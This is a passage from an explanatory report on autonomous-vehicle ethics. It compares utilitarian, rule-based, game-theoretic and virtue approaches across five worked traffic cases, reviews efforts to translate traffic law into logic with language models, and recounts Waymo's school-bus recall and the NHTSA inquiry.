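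Suppose an AV loses one unit of reward each time it lets a bus pull out, and the template lets out 80% of buses. If *L* is the average squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, the AV does best to let out a share of

0.8 − 1 / (2λ)

At λ = 1 this is 30% of buses, and at λ = 5, 70%. Earlier researchers found the same pattern in a simulation based on the video game *Papers, Please*, where the system chose an honest action more often as λ rose. But a considerate driver lets a bus out when there is room and nobody behind will have to brake hard, rather than letting out a random 80% of buses. Unless the template varies with the circumstances, it reproduces how often a good driver gives way but not their judgement about when to do so.

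Under the rest of the plan, the system would learn from imperfect human examples and keep separate scores for goals such as safety and fairness. A strict safety filter would come first, and software would then choose between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one according to the context. Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own, and they wonder whether any such system must eventually reduce its ethics to a single reward. Their proposed tests are still useful, because a car that has really acquired a habit of leaving cyclists enough room should keep doing so when its operator starts to reward shorter journeys.

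### Whether people care about a driver's character

Dubljević and colleagues have studied whether people judge drivers partly by their character, or only by what they did and how it turned out. They call their theory the agent–deed–consequence model. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) reported the first traffic experiment in *Morality on the road*. They asked 274 philosophers to read two short stories each and rate the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent who is either caring or abusive is late for the school run and approaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

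All three factors affected the ratings. Obeying the rule explained about 9.8% of the variation, character 5.1% and the outcome 3.8%. However, the other story, about taking a cat to the vet, explained very little of the variation. In the school-run story alone, character explained 15%, the rule 12% and the outcome 4%. Caring parents who sped up averaged 4.6, about the same as abusive parents who stopped, at 4.7. Caring parents who stopped averaged 7.8.

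In *Goodness behind a wheel*, the same group (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with slightly altered stories and 457 ethicists. About half of them read the stories, and the rest watched computer-generated videos. The table shows by how many points each favourable feature changed the rating. The last column gives the overall effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

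| Feature | Written version | Video | Overall *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.06 | +3.72 | 1.21 |
| Rule obeyed | −1.37 | +1.66 | 0.07 |
| No collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | 0.53 |

Character had the largest effect. Obeying the rule made almost no difference overall, because it raised ratings from people who watched the video and lowered ratings from people who read the text. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that some readers may have found the violation justified in the circumstances, but they could not test this with their design. In a second study, 146 students each watched fifteen clips on a screen that surrounded them. Across both studies, character influenced judgements more consistently than rules or outcomes did.

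The importance of rules therefore changed a great deal between two similar experiments, while character mattered in both. Participants who favoured different moral theories also gave each factor similar weight, which both groups of researchers take as a hopeful sign for shared standards. But the experiments used minor incidents, where the theories hardly conflict, so this agreement does not predict agreement about whom to protect in a serious crash.

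All the drivers in the experiments were human, so the results are weaker evidence about AVs than about people. In the school-run story, "character" means how a parent treats a child, which has little to do with driving, and participants may simply have disliked the abusive parent. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that an AV's goals and its style of braking, accelerating and interacting could take the place of character, but they did not test this. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that participants saw actual outcomes instead of risks, so an unlucky driver may have seemed more careless than a lucky one who took the same chance. The results make it plausible that people will judge AVs partly by what their driving seems to reveal about them, but do not show that people would be justified in doing so.

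### Acting well without the right reasons

Constantinescu and Crisp, whose argument Gibea and Uszkai adopt, hold that a virtuous agent does the right thing, for the right reasons and in the right circumstances. A considerate driver brakes for a pedestrian because the pedestrian matters to them. An AV might brake in exactly the same way, but Constantinescu and Crisp think training can give a machine competent behaviour without an understanding of why the behaviour is good.

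Sison and Redín (2021) similarly argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that a cash machine that pays out the correct amount is reliable but not honest. Even a sophisticated machine, they argue, only selects the means to a goal that people have given it. Moral agency also extends to every part of life, so skill in a single activity such as chess would not be enough. By the same reasoning, an AV that always gives way is reliable but not generous.

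Groff and Symons allow, for the sake of argument, that a machine might acquire the habits of a nice teenager, but they deny that it could acquire practical wisdom. In their view, a machine either follows rules or generalises from examples, and no rule determines when to break a rule. A machine trained to respect individuals and to be fair would need further training to learn which principle takes priority in which cases, and that training might conflict with something else.

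But people face the same regress, and they also learn from a limited number of experiences. Nobody can write practical wisdom down as a rule, but this does not show that a trained network could never have it, since networks recognise cyclists even though nobody can write a complete rule for doing so. Groff and Symons also take their examples of machines' limits from 2022 chatbots, which far more capable systems have since replaced. Their argument now rests mainly on Aristotle's view that practical wisdom is a different kind of power from habit, and they acknowledge that a Kantian or a utilitarian need not accept that distinction.

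Gibea and Uszkai accept that AVs cannot be virtuous but argue that they don't need to be. A car with "functional" driving phronesis would behave as a wise driver does, and that would be enough to solve coordination problems. For road safety this seems largely right. If a car leaves a cyclist enough room, she is equally safe whether or not it cares about her. Waymo's injury record also suggests that a car needs no feelings to drive more safely than people do, although its cars' behaviour in the power cut shows that cars with a good record can still show poor judgement in an unfamiliar situation.

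Reasons still matter indirectly, because they affect what a driver does when something new happens. Someone who slows down for stopped buses because they may hide a child will also react to the football in the earlier example, while a car that had only learned to slow down for buses might not. Functional judgement is therefore enough only if the car responds to the features that make a situation dangerous, not just to features that happened to accompany danger in its training. In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor considered artificial practical wisdom unachievable for the foreseeable future but still a useful ideal, because it gives engineers a reason to criticise designs that are too rigid or simple.

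Imitating people may also be the wrong aim in some respects. *Virtues for AI* argues that AI systems differ so much from humans that they need virtues of their own. An AV doesn't lose its temper in a queue, so it doesn't need patience in the human sense. But hundreds of cars with the same software can request help at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, and no tradition of human virtue covers that situation. One virtue for a fleet might be coping safely when help is slow to arrive.

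*Virtue in the Machine* (Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati, 2025) gives Aristotle a more limited role. It argues that high-risk systems, among which it counts AVs, cannot deliberate about their ultimate goals, so people have to define those goals in advance. On this view, Aristotelian ethics is better suited to evaluating such systems' behaviour than to designing them. The paper's detailed examples concern border control and justice, but the distinction makes sense for driving too. Engineers could build a car from constraints and cost functions, and experienced drivers, cyclists and pedestrians could judge whether it drives well.

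Explaining a decision after an injury is a separate problem. A utilitarian machine's decision can be explained by the harms it compared, and a rule-based machine's by the rule it followed. Berberich and Diepold admit that explaining a decision based on learned virtues would require showing how the machine's experience had formed them, which is especially hard with a neural network. Yet they think an injured person has a right to an explanation, which safe behaviour in other cases does not provide.

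## What each approach recommends in the same five cases

The approaches differ most clearly when applied to the same cases. The five here are a child in front of a tunnel, a bystander beside a road, two cyclists, an ambulance and a queue of traffic. All the numbers are illustrative. Verdicts with a named source are published, and the rest are derived for this report.

### A child falls in front of a tunnel

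The philosopher Jason Millar devised the tunnel problem. In the version in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), a child trips while running across a single-lane mountain road at the entrance to a tunnel, and the car must hit either the child or the wall. One person is certain to die in both cases, so a car that minimises expected deaths has no reason to prefer one option over the other.

Suppose instead that braking kills the child with probability 0.8 and swerving kills the passenger with probability 0.5. A car that minimises expected harm then swerves. It would brake only if it valued the passenger's life at more than 1.6 times the child's.

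Under maximin the car also swerves, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.5 if it swerves and 0.2 if it brakes. The answer can change if the car counts years of life. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben accepts that the method in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* could include such a measure. It can favour older people, although those who want it usually hope to favour the young. If survivors live to 85, a ten-year-old child has 75 years left and a 60-year-old passenger has 25. The lowest expected number of remaining years is then 15 if the car brakes (0.2 × 75, for the child) and 12.5 if it swerves (0.5 × 25, for the passenger). Maximin chooses the higher minimum, so the car brakes and protects the passenger.

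Ranked rules give conflicting answers. Gerdes and Thornton's first law forbids hitting a pedestrian, and none of their laws mentions the passenger. Their car would swerve into the wall to avoid the child, even if the crash were certain to kill the passenger and the child would probably survive being hit.

In the similar case of the children and the cliff, the German Ethics Commission rejected any duty of self-sacrifice. It also objected to a programmer making the choice, because even if the programmer chose correctly, the person in the car would no longer be deciding whether to risk their own life. The code therefore permits the car to brake, but it also protects uninvolved people, and a child who has fallen into the road might count as one.

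Hölzer would have the car brake, as in any other crash. UN Regulation 157 is less clear, because its requirement that a swerve be at least as safe as braking can be read in two ways. If the swerve must be as safe for each person, the car must brake, because swerving would endanger a passenger and braking would not. If the swerve only has to be as safe for everyone taken together, it meets the requirement.

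Millar thinks the passenger should decide. In medicine, patients choose whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation, and doctors who impose a treatment are being paternalistic. Millar sees the tunnel problem as a similar end-of-life decision, which designers have no authority to make for the passenger. But a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life. A reader's comment on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* offers a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

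Leaving the choice to passengers would produce different answers. In a reader poll reported in Robohub's *My autonomous car, my safety*, 64% wanted the car to continue and 36% wanted it to swerve. Almost half the participants found the choice easy.

In the Oxford article, the philosopher Roger Crisp tries to reach a verdict without settling which moral view is correct. Some people think a driver who hits the child kills unjustly, and others think drivers may protect themselves, but few think swerving would be wrong. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve, and Crisp would program cars to do the same. This argument works better for drivers than for cars, because sacrificing one's own life may be admirable, but programming a car to swerve sacrifices someone else's, which many people think is wrong.

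Virtue ethics gives no clear verdict on the swerve. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, finds it hard to think of any virtue-ethical ideas about how a car should crash. Game theory gives no verdict either, because a child who has tripped can no longer choose what to do.

### Slowing down before the tunnel

A virtue ethicist can object that a good driver would have been going more slowly, because the road is narrow, the tunnel restricts the car's room to manoeuvre, and a child was nearby. Suppose the child falls 20 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². A car travelling at 80 km/h hits the child at 69 km/h. At 50 km/h, it hits the child at 11 km/h. At 45 km/h, it stops with more than two metres to spare, so the driver does not have to choose between two lives.

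This is the best advice on the tunnel case, but supporters of other approaches can give it too. The Ethics Commission asks for defensive driving in its fifth rule, and a utilitarian would slow down if the expected benefit to children outweighed the delay. Virtue ethics adds attention to the skill of noticing the child in time.

The advice leaves open how slowly the car should travel. If the child falls only ten metres ahead, the car travelling at 45 km/h hits the child at 37 km/h, and only a car travelling below about 32 km/h can stop in time. Another reader of Crisp's article imagines manufacturers discovering that almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists could be prevented if cars drove at 80% of the speed limit, though journeys would take 25% longer. Some people would call such driving careful and others timid, and the idea of a good driver is not enough to decide who is right.

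The advice also does not help a car that has slowed down sensibly and still cannot stop. Nyholm points out that a slippery road or heavy traffic behind can rule out braking, and considers it "deeply irresponsible" to plan only for crashes with an obvious best response.

### Five people in the road and one bystander

Five people step into the road, too close for the AV to stop. If it brakes, each of them has a 0.3 chance of dying. If it swerves on to the pavement, an uninvolved bystander has a 0.9 chance of dying. Expected deaths are 1.5 for braking and 0.9 for swerving, so a car that minimises expected harm swerves.

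That verdict depends on an accurate count. With three people in the road the options tie, and with two the car should brake. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot always determine how many people are present. If two of the five were hidden behind the other three, the car would count three people and have no reason to prefer swerving. The verdict also assumes that the car should minimise the number of deaths. If the five people's risks are independent, braking has an 83% chance of killing at least one of them, while swerving has a 90% chance of killing the bystander. A manufacturer that mainly wanted to avoid fatal crashes, however many people died in each, would have its cars brake.

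Under maximin the car brakes, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.7 if it brakes and 0.1 if it swerves. It would do the same with a hundred people in the road, although 30 of them would die on average.

The German code also favours braking, because the bystander is uninvolved. UN Regulation 157 leads to the same result. According to the text on Lexploria, it requires the car to avoid a collision when it can do so safely "without causing another one". Hölzer adds that most dilemmas of this kind would probably result from someone's unlawful behaviour, and doubts that a car should weigh law-abiding people's lives against those of the people who caused the danger. In Bigman and Gray's survey, which also offered equal treatment as an option, 53.1% preferred to spare people who had obeyed the rules.

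Maximin and the code recommend the same action here for different reasons, and changing one probability would make their recommendations differ. If the bystander's chance of dying were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the car would swerve under maximin, because everyone would then have at least a 0.8 chance of survival. The code would still forbid endangering the bystander to protect the others.

Some duty-based views don't require braking. Hölzer recounts Philippa Foot's argument that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. Foot's trolley driver kills someone whichever track the trolley takes, so the driver faces a conflict between two duties not to harm and may choose the smaller harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson contrasted this driver with a bystander at a switch, who would only let five people die by doing nothing. An AV heading towards five people seems more like the driver. If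 so, Foot's argument permits it to swerve, and the German code forbids this only because it gives uninvolved people special protection.

Gerdes and Thornton's laws do not settle the case, because the car hits a pedestrian whether or not it swerves. The car swerves if each person hit counts as a separate violation, but the options tie if hitting any number of people counts as one violation. Goodall recommends that a car "brake and evade" when its rules conflict, but this does not help when evading one group means hitting somebody else.

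Public opinion doesn't provide a simple rule either. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses survey data from Bonnefon and colleagues to derive three principles: protect law-abiding people, protect the majority and protect children. If the five people crossed illegally, the first two principles conflict. Li and colleagues let the priority order vary by scenario, so a programmer would still need a reason for putting one principle first in this case.

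Virtue ethics again offers more guidance on how to drive before the crash than during it. A good driver might have seen five people waiting at the kerb and slowed down, but once they are in the road, a considerate driver has reason to protect both them and the bystander. Game theory makes no separate recommendation because nobody has time to respond.

The case looks different as a policy for a whole fleet, because the Commission judges general programming differently from a decision about identifiable people. An interview in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* confirms this distinction. If everyone were equally likely to be in any of the six positions, programming every car in the fleet to swerve would reduce each person's chance of dying in such an incident from 25% to 15%. It seems the Commission would allow this sort of program.

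But the risk would rise for careful pedestrians, who would only ever be the bystander, so the code still favours braking. A rule utilitarian might agree if swerving made people afraid to use the pavement, but would have to show that this fear outweighed the lives saved.

Nyholm also questions justifying crash rules by what self-interested people would accept beforehand, because after a crash people want a moral value or principle that directly justifies what the car did. The bystander's family might accept that the car was programmed to save more lives, but they would be less likely to accept that the bystander had implicitly agreed to a favourable gamble.

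### Two cyclists and one helmet

The helmet problem comes from Goodall's example of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Goodall thought many people would consider it unfair for a car to hit the one with the helmet, because that would target people who paid for protection.

A similar problem can arise without a crash. Suppose an AV has to pass between two cyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet, with three metres of space to divide between them. Doubling the gap reduces the chance of a collision to a quarter, and a collision is twice as likely to kill the cyclist without a helmet. In the table, a risk of 100 is the helmeted cyclist's risk when the car drives midway between the two.

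| Aim | Gap to helmeted cyclist | Gap to other cyclist | Helmeted cyclist's risk | Other cyclist's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal room | 1.50 m | 1.50 m | 100 | 200 |
| Least total harm | 1.33 m | 1.67 m | 128 | 161 |
| Maximin | 1.24 m | 1.76 m | 146 | 146 |

To minimise harm, the car moves 17 centimetres towards the helmeted cyclist. This reduces total risk by about 4% but raises that cyclist's risk by 28%. Under maximin, the car moves further, until both cyclists are equally likely to die.

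If neither cyclist wore a helmet, the car would drive in the middle and each would face a risk of 200. A cyclist who put on a helmet would halve their own risk if the car stayed in the middle, but would lose more than a quarter of that benefit if the car minimised total harm, and nearly half if it followed maximin. Leben's reply that such dilemmas are too rare to discourage helmets is therefore less convincing in everyday traffic, where cars pass cyclists all the time.

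For a fleet, the effect on helmet use can reverse the utilitarian verdict. Moving towards the helmeted cyclist reduces the total risk from 300 to 289, but if that cyclist responds by giving up the helmet, the total rises to 400. The policy is worse than driving in the middle if it causes more than about one in ten of these cyclists to stop wearing a helmet. The real threshold would be lower, because those cyclists would also lose protection in crashes that involve no AV. An act utilitarian deciding about one pass could ignore this effect, since a single manoeuvre will not change anyone's habits. Game theory can help predict how many cyclists would stop wearing helmets, but it does not determine whether the policy is fair.

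A rule that gives every cyclist the same room keeps the car in the middle. Nyholm draws a similar lesson from Kant, that rules should apply equally to everyone and give nobody an unjustified advantage in a crash. It is less clear whether the German code's ban on personal distinctions applies here, since a helmet is not a personal feature like age or gender.

The ban clearly applies to age and sex, which a harm-minimising car could also use. Goodall cites crash statistics in which a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same crash, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that recognised these traits would have the same reason to steer towards young men as towards people wearing helmets. An engineer might not have to program this preference. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) warn in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* that an algorithm can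 learn correlations from data that lead it to impose more risk on certain groups.

IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* lists equal treatment among the aims of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, but this can also mean different things. The car drives in the middle if equal treatment means equal room, but moves 26 centimetres towards the person wearing a helmet if it means equal risk.

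A virtuous driver may also feel a conflict. Care is a reason to leave more room for the more vulnerable cyclist, while fairness is a reason not to take advantage of the other cyclist's caution. A sensible driver would probably slow down and pass the cyclists one at a time, which avoids the problem if there is room and time. Otherwise, the idea of a good driver is not precise enough to set the car's position to within 20 centimetres, and an engineer would need some other reason to choose a position.

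### An ambulance behind the car

An AV is waiting at a red light when an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind it. The light will stay red for another 30 seconds. The AV can wait, or move a couple of metres over the stop line and to one side to let the ambulance pass.

Suppose that a 30-second delay raises an urgent patient's chance of dying by 3 in 1,000, and that only one ambulance in 100 carries such a patient. Waiting causes 3 deaths per 100,000 cases. If moving forward causes a fatal crash once in 1,000,000 cases, a harm-minimising AV should move. If parked lorries hide the crossing traffic and raise the risk of a fatal crash to 1 in 10,000, the AV should wait.

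Under a ranked rulebook, the AV's decision depends on whether the rules cover emergency vehicles. If they don't, and stopping at red lights ranks above making progress, the AV stays where it is. Goodall warns that machines apply rules literally. For example, a rule against letting anyone come to harm would forbid emergency braking because it might give the passengers whiplash.

Engineers can add a rule about making way for emergency vehicles and rank it below avoiding collisions but above staying behind the stop line. Amendments to UN Regulation 157 adopted in June 2022 similarly included responsiveness to emergency vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The German code's priority for human life would also support making way.

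Maximin gives the same verdict because the patient is worst off, but this reasoning is troubling. Suppose the patient's chance of survival is 60% if the AV waits and 60.3% if it moves. Under maximin, the AV would move even if this gave a passing motorcyclist a 30% chance of dying, because the motorcyclist would still be more likely to survive than the patient. Minimising expected harm would rule this out.

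In game-theoretic terms, the drivers want the same outcome but have to coordinate. If two cars are waiting side by side and the ambulance needs to pass between them, one should move left and the other right. If both move the same way, they may still block it. The siren alerts everyone to the ambulance, but drivers need a law or custom to know which way to move.

A good driver would also make way, after checking for pedestrians and crossing traffic, and would go no further than necessary. Respect for the law is a virtue, but a driver with practical wisdom would clearly cross the line here. Staying behind it while a patient's condition gets worse would be the blind obedience that Berberich and Diepold criticise.

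A fleet policy needs more safeguards. If every AV crossed the line on hearing a siren, people could use recordings to send cars into junctions, so the AV should see an ambulance before it crosses. It should also be able to make way without waiting for remote staff, since one emergency could affect dozens of cars at once.

### A queue that leaves no gap

An AV has stopped at the end of a slip road because the drivers in the main lane are moving at walking pace and leaving no gap. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that rules such as "hitting the brakes" cannot settle how AVs should distribute risk in regular traffic. Braking does not resolve this case, because the AV still has to merge to get its passengers home.

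Suppose that pushing in delays each of 50 drivers by two seconds, or 100 seconds in total, and that a natural gap will open in a minute. If the AV has one passenger and nobody is behind it, it should wait, because 60 seconds of delay is less than 100. If ten other single-occupant cars are stuck behind it, the total delay from waiting is 660 seconds, so pushing in saves 560 seconds. At $18 an hour, that time is worth $2.80. The AV should then push in if the chance of a minor collision costing $5,000 is one in ten thousand, an expected cost of 50 cents, but not if it is one in a thousand.

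A strict distance rule could keep the AV waiting much longer. With the response time and braking figures from the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example, two cars moving at 2 m/s must stay 2.1 metres apart. An AV 4.5 metres long would need an opening of almost nine metres. If other drivers leave only three metres, it cannot merge until traffic thins out. A rulebook that accepted a smaller gap after a minute's wait would solve the problem, but someone would have to decide how small that gap could be.

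Game theory is most useful here because the other drivers can respond. Suppose a car passes every three seconds and one driver in 50 lets in a signalling car. The AV would wait about 150 seconds on average. If also edging forward raises that share to one driver in five, the average wait falls to about 15 seconds. The AV must still stop if the next driver does not yield. This tactic will get the AV into the lane, but does not show whether its passenger deserves to go first.

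Maximin's recommendation depends on what the car measures. If the car compares only chances of survival, it waits for as long as edging forward adds any risk to the person in greatest danger. If it compares delays, it favours whoever would otherwise wait longest, who might be the AV's passenger or a driver who has already spent half an hour in the main lane.

A good driver would signal, edge forward gently and let somebody else in later. Gibea and Uszkai's account of Bucharest suggests that the right amount of assertiveness depends on the city. A wise local driver might merge in five seconds where a polite visitor would wait five minutes, but a merge that is quick or follows local custom isn't necessarily fair to the people behind.

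A manufacturer deciding for a whole fleet can create openings in the main lane, which a single AV waiting to merge cannot do. If one in ten cars in the main lane is an AV that always lets one car in, an opening appears at the end of the slip road about every 30 seconds.

### One manoeuvre or a policy for every car

Nyholm argues that applying a moral theory requires knowing who is making the decision. The car chooses one manoeuvre, while its designer or a regulator chooses how thousands of cars will behave. For a utilitarian, this difference can reverse the recommendation. In the tunnel case, swerving minimises expected deaths, but Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a policy of swerving could delay the switch to safer cars.

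Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a region. Replacing them all with AVs would reduce this to 10 if the cars minimised harm in every crash, or 11 if they protected their passengers. If passenger-protecting AVs attracted 60% of trips, about 47 people would die each year. If harm-minimising AVs attracted only 50%, 55 would die. Even at 59% of trips, harm-minimising AVs would result in slightly more deaths than passenger-protecting AVs at 60%.

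A utilitarian might therefore choose the passenger-protecting cars, as Nyholm suggests, despite preferring to swerve in any particular crash. This argument would lose its force once AVs had replaced most human drivers, or if passengers did not care about the setting. Nyholm also mentions that falsely promising to protect passengers could maximise utility, but this has the same drawbacks as bluffing pedestrians about whether a car will stop.

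People outside the car may also respond to a policy. Crisp worries that someone could step in front of a car on purpose to make it swerve. For every ten children who fell in front of the tunnel, eight children would die if cars braked, and five passengers would die if cars swerved. But if swerving also attracted more than six deliberate attempts for every ten accidents, more than eight passengers would die, and braking would be the better policy. If cars could not tell an accident from a deliberate attempt, Crisp thinks that perhaps they should all continue.

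Duties change less when moving from a single act to a policy, because someone who accepts a duty already intends it to apply to every similar case. Virtue ethics also concerns settled dispositions, but a good driver can adapt them to the people present, while a manufacturer has to decide how much its software may adapt.

In the table, verdicts that name a source are published for the case or a close variant.

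| Case | Expected harm | Ranked rules | Game theory and maximin | Virtue ethics | Effect of choosing for a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child at tunnel | Swerve | Gerdes and Thornton's laws: swerve. Ethics Commission: no duty of self-sacrifice. Hölzer: brake | Game theory: no verdict. Maximin: swerve | Nyholm: hardly any guidance. Derived: slow down earlier | Braking may be better if swerving deters passengers or invites deliberate attempts |
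| Five people or bystander | Swerve | Ethics Commission: do not sacrifice the uninvolved, so brake | Game theory: no verdict. Maximin: brake | No crash verdict; slow down earlier | Swerving lowers average risk but raises it for people who stay on the pavement |
| Two cyclists | Goodall: hit the helmeted rider. Derived: move towards the helmet | Equal room | Game theory: predicts helmet use. Maximin: move further towards the helmet | Pass one at a time if possible | Driving in the middle may be better if people give up helmets |
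| Ambulance | Make way if the junction is clear | Make way only if a rule ranks it above the stop line | Game theory: coordinate. Maximin: make way, even at high risk to others | Make way carefully | Cars need to recognise false sirens and act without remote help |
| Dense queue | Compare total delay and collision risk | Wait for a safe gap, unless the rules relax | Game theory: signal and edge in. Maximin: depends on whether it measures survival or delay | Edge in gently and return the favour | AVs in the main lane can create gaps |

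## Whether good driving can be written down and checked

In the ambulance case, a car that follows ranked rules makes way only if somebody has written a rule about ambulances, while a good driver makes way without one. Virtue ethicists conclude that no list of rules can cover all of good driving. Defenders of rules answer that a regulator can inspect and enforce a standard only if somebody has stated it. Both claims could be true, so the practical question is how much of good driving rules can cover. Traffic law is a natural place to look, because legislators have already written it down.

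### Translating traffic law into logic

A computer can check a drive against a law only if the law is in a form it can evaluate. Engineers often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers manually translated German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking into temporal logic, and later did the same for junction rules. Some versions of the logic also measure by how much a drive keeps or breaks a rule. Encoding an entire traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a small part.

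Language models have made larger attempts possible. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used four of them to translate 108 sections of Virginia's driving code into formulas. The models' initial formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a set of simple robot instructions. The sections of law averaged 273 words and the robot instructions nine. The paper's software finds imaginary drives on which the formulas give different results, uses language models to check those drives against the text of the law, and repeats the process until the formulas converge.

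To test the results, reviewers looked at the shortest drive that broke each formula and decided whether it also broke the law. It did for 89 of the 106 formulas they reviewed, or 84%. This is a necessary condition for a correct translation, but not a sufficient one. Virginia's law on emergency vehicles shows the difference. The software translated it roughly as

always [(A and not O) → eventually (S and ((S until E) or always S))]

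Here A means an emergency vehicle is approaching with its siren and lights on, and O means a police officer is directing traffic. S means the car has stopped at the edge of the road, clear of any junction. E means the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching or an officer has taken over.

The law requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit, but the formula's "eventually" sets no deadline. A car could ignore the ambulance, park at the kerb twenty minutes later and still satisfy the formula, because E would be true by then. The reviewers' test would miss this mistake, because a drive breaks the formula only if the car never pulls over, and such a drive also breaks the law.

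In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) apply a different check to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. A language model translates each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In their experiments on traffic and wildlife law, rules that failed this check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed. But agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, because both versions could omit the same detail, such as a deadline for pulling over.

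### Where the law resists

Vague terms are the most obvious obstacle. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had a language model translate twenty rules into the programming language Prolog. Using three different methods, it translated 15, 12 and 11 of them correctly. Where a rule required a safe distance, the model tended to write a condition called "safe distance" without defining it in metres. Saha and colleagues' software reduced Virginia's law on aggressive driving, which lists offences such as speeding and following too closely, to a formula meaning that a car must never drive aggressively. The formula is faithful to the law, but an engineer could not use it to test a car.

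Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, explains that laws contain vague terms such as "safe" because nobody can foresee every exception. A court can decide later what the term means in a particular case, when it knows the facts. A car has to decide at once, so its designers must replace "safe" with a number, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for following distance, or train the car to recognise what is safe.

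Written exceptions cause less trouble than unwritten ones. About 23% of the Virginia sections contain "unless" and 30% contain "except", and Saha and colleagues report that their software handled these clauses correctly. Zin and colleagues' twenty rules illustrate the harder case. They all come from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids a driver to cross the line to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. Another sometimes allows a vehicle's load to stick out over it. A third says that drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", which no translation can make precise until somebody decides what counts as exceptional. A virtue ethicist can point out that situations kept arising that the existing rule about the line didn't cover, and a defender of rules can reply that the courts stated a new rule each time.

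The translated rules also did not consistently show which duty took priority when two conflicted. Prolog has no built-in way to represent time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban. Temporal logic solves the problem with time, and a rulebook solves the problem of priority if somebody can justify the order of its rules.

Even a perfectly translated law helps only if the car applies it in the right place. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) linked 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to a catalogue of road features, weather and traffic, so that software could find the provisions that apply to a scene. A language model then derived what the car must and must not do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human-written answers, it scored 0.73 for required actions and 0.77 for forbidden ones, compared with 0.36 and 0.39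 for the best rival methods. These scores measure shared wording, not the proportion of instructions that were legally correct.

The same language model did well on questions like those in a driving-licence exam, but poorly when it had to work out the law for a realistic scene without this help. This gap seems to fit Aristotle's distinction between knowing general truths and judging particular cases, though Jian and colleagues narrowed it by describing the scene more explicitly rather than by giving the model more driving experience.

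They also tested 20 experimental AVs at a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. In 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, 85% of the AVs crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians at marked crossings. These rates don't represent ordinary driving, but they show that the AVs broke even rules that are easy to write down clearly, such as a ban on crossing a double solid line.

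### Waymo and the school buses

Robotaxis have had similar trouble with a clear rule. According to Education Week (2026), every American state requires drivers in both directions on a two-lane road without a median to stop for a stopped school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm while children get on or off. Saha and colleagues' software expresses Virginia's version of the rule with the "until" operator.

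In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The software had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 change to how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and sent the car on.

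Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. The software already had both rules but ranked them in the wrong order, and the mistake stayed hidden until a change elsewhere in the software made the two rules conflict.

This gives defenders of rules some support, since Waymo could state the fault in a sentence and correct it within weeks, but violations continued after the correction. Education Week reports that on 19 December a Waymo car in Austin moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo had been asked, in a letter listing 19 incidents, to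 stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

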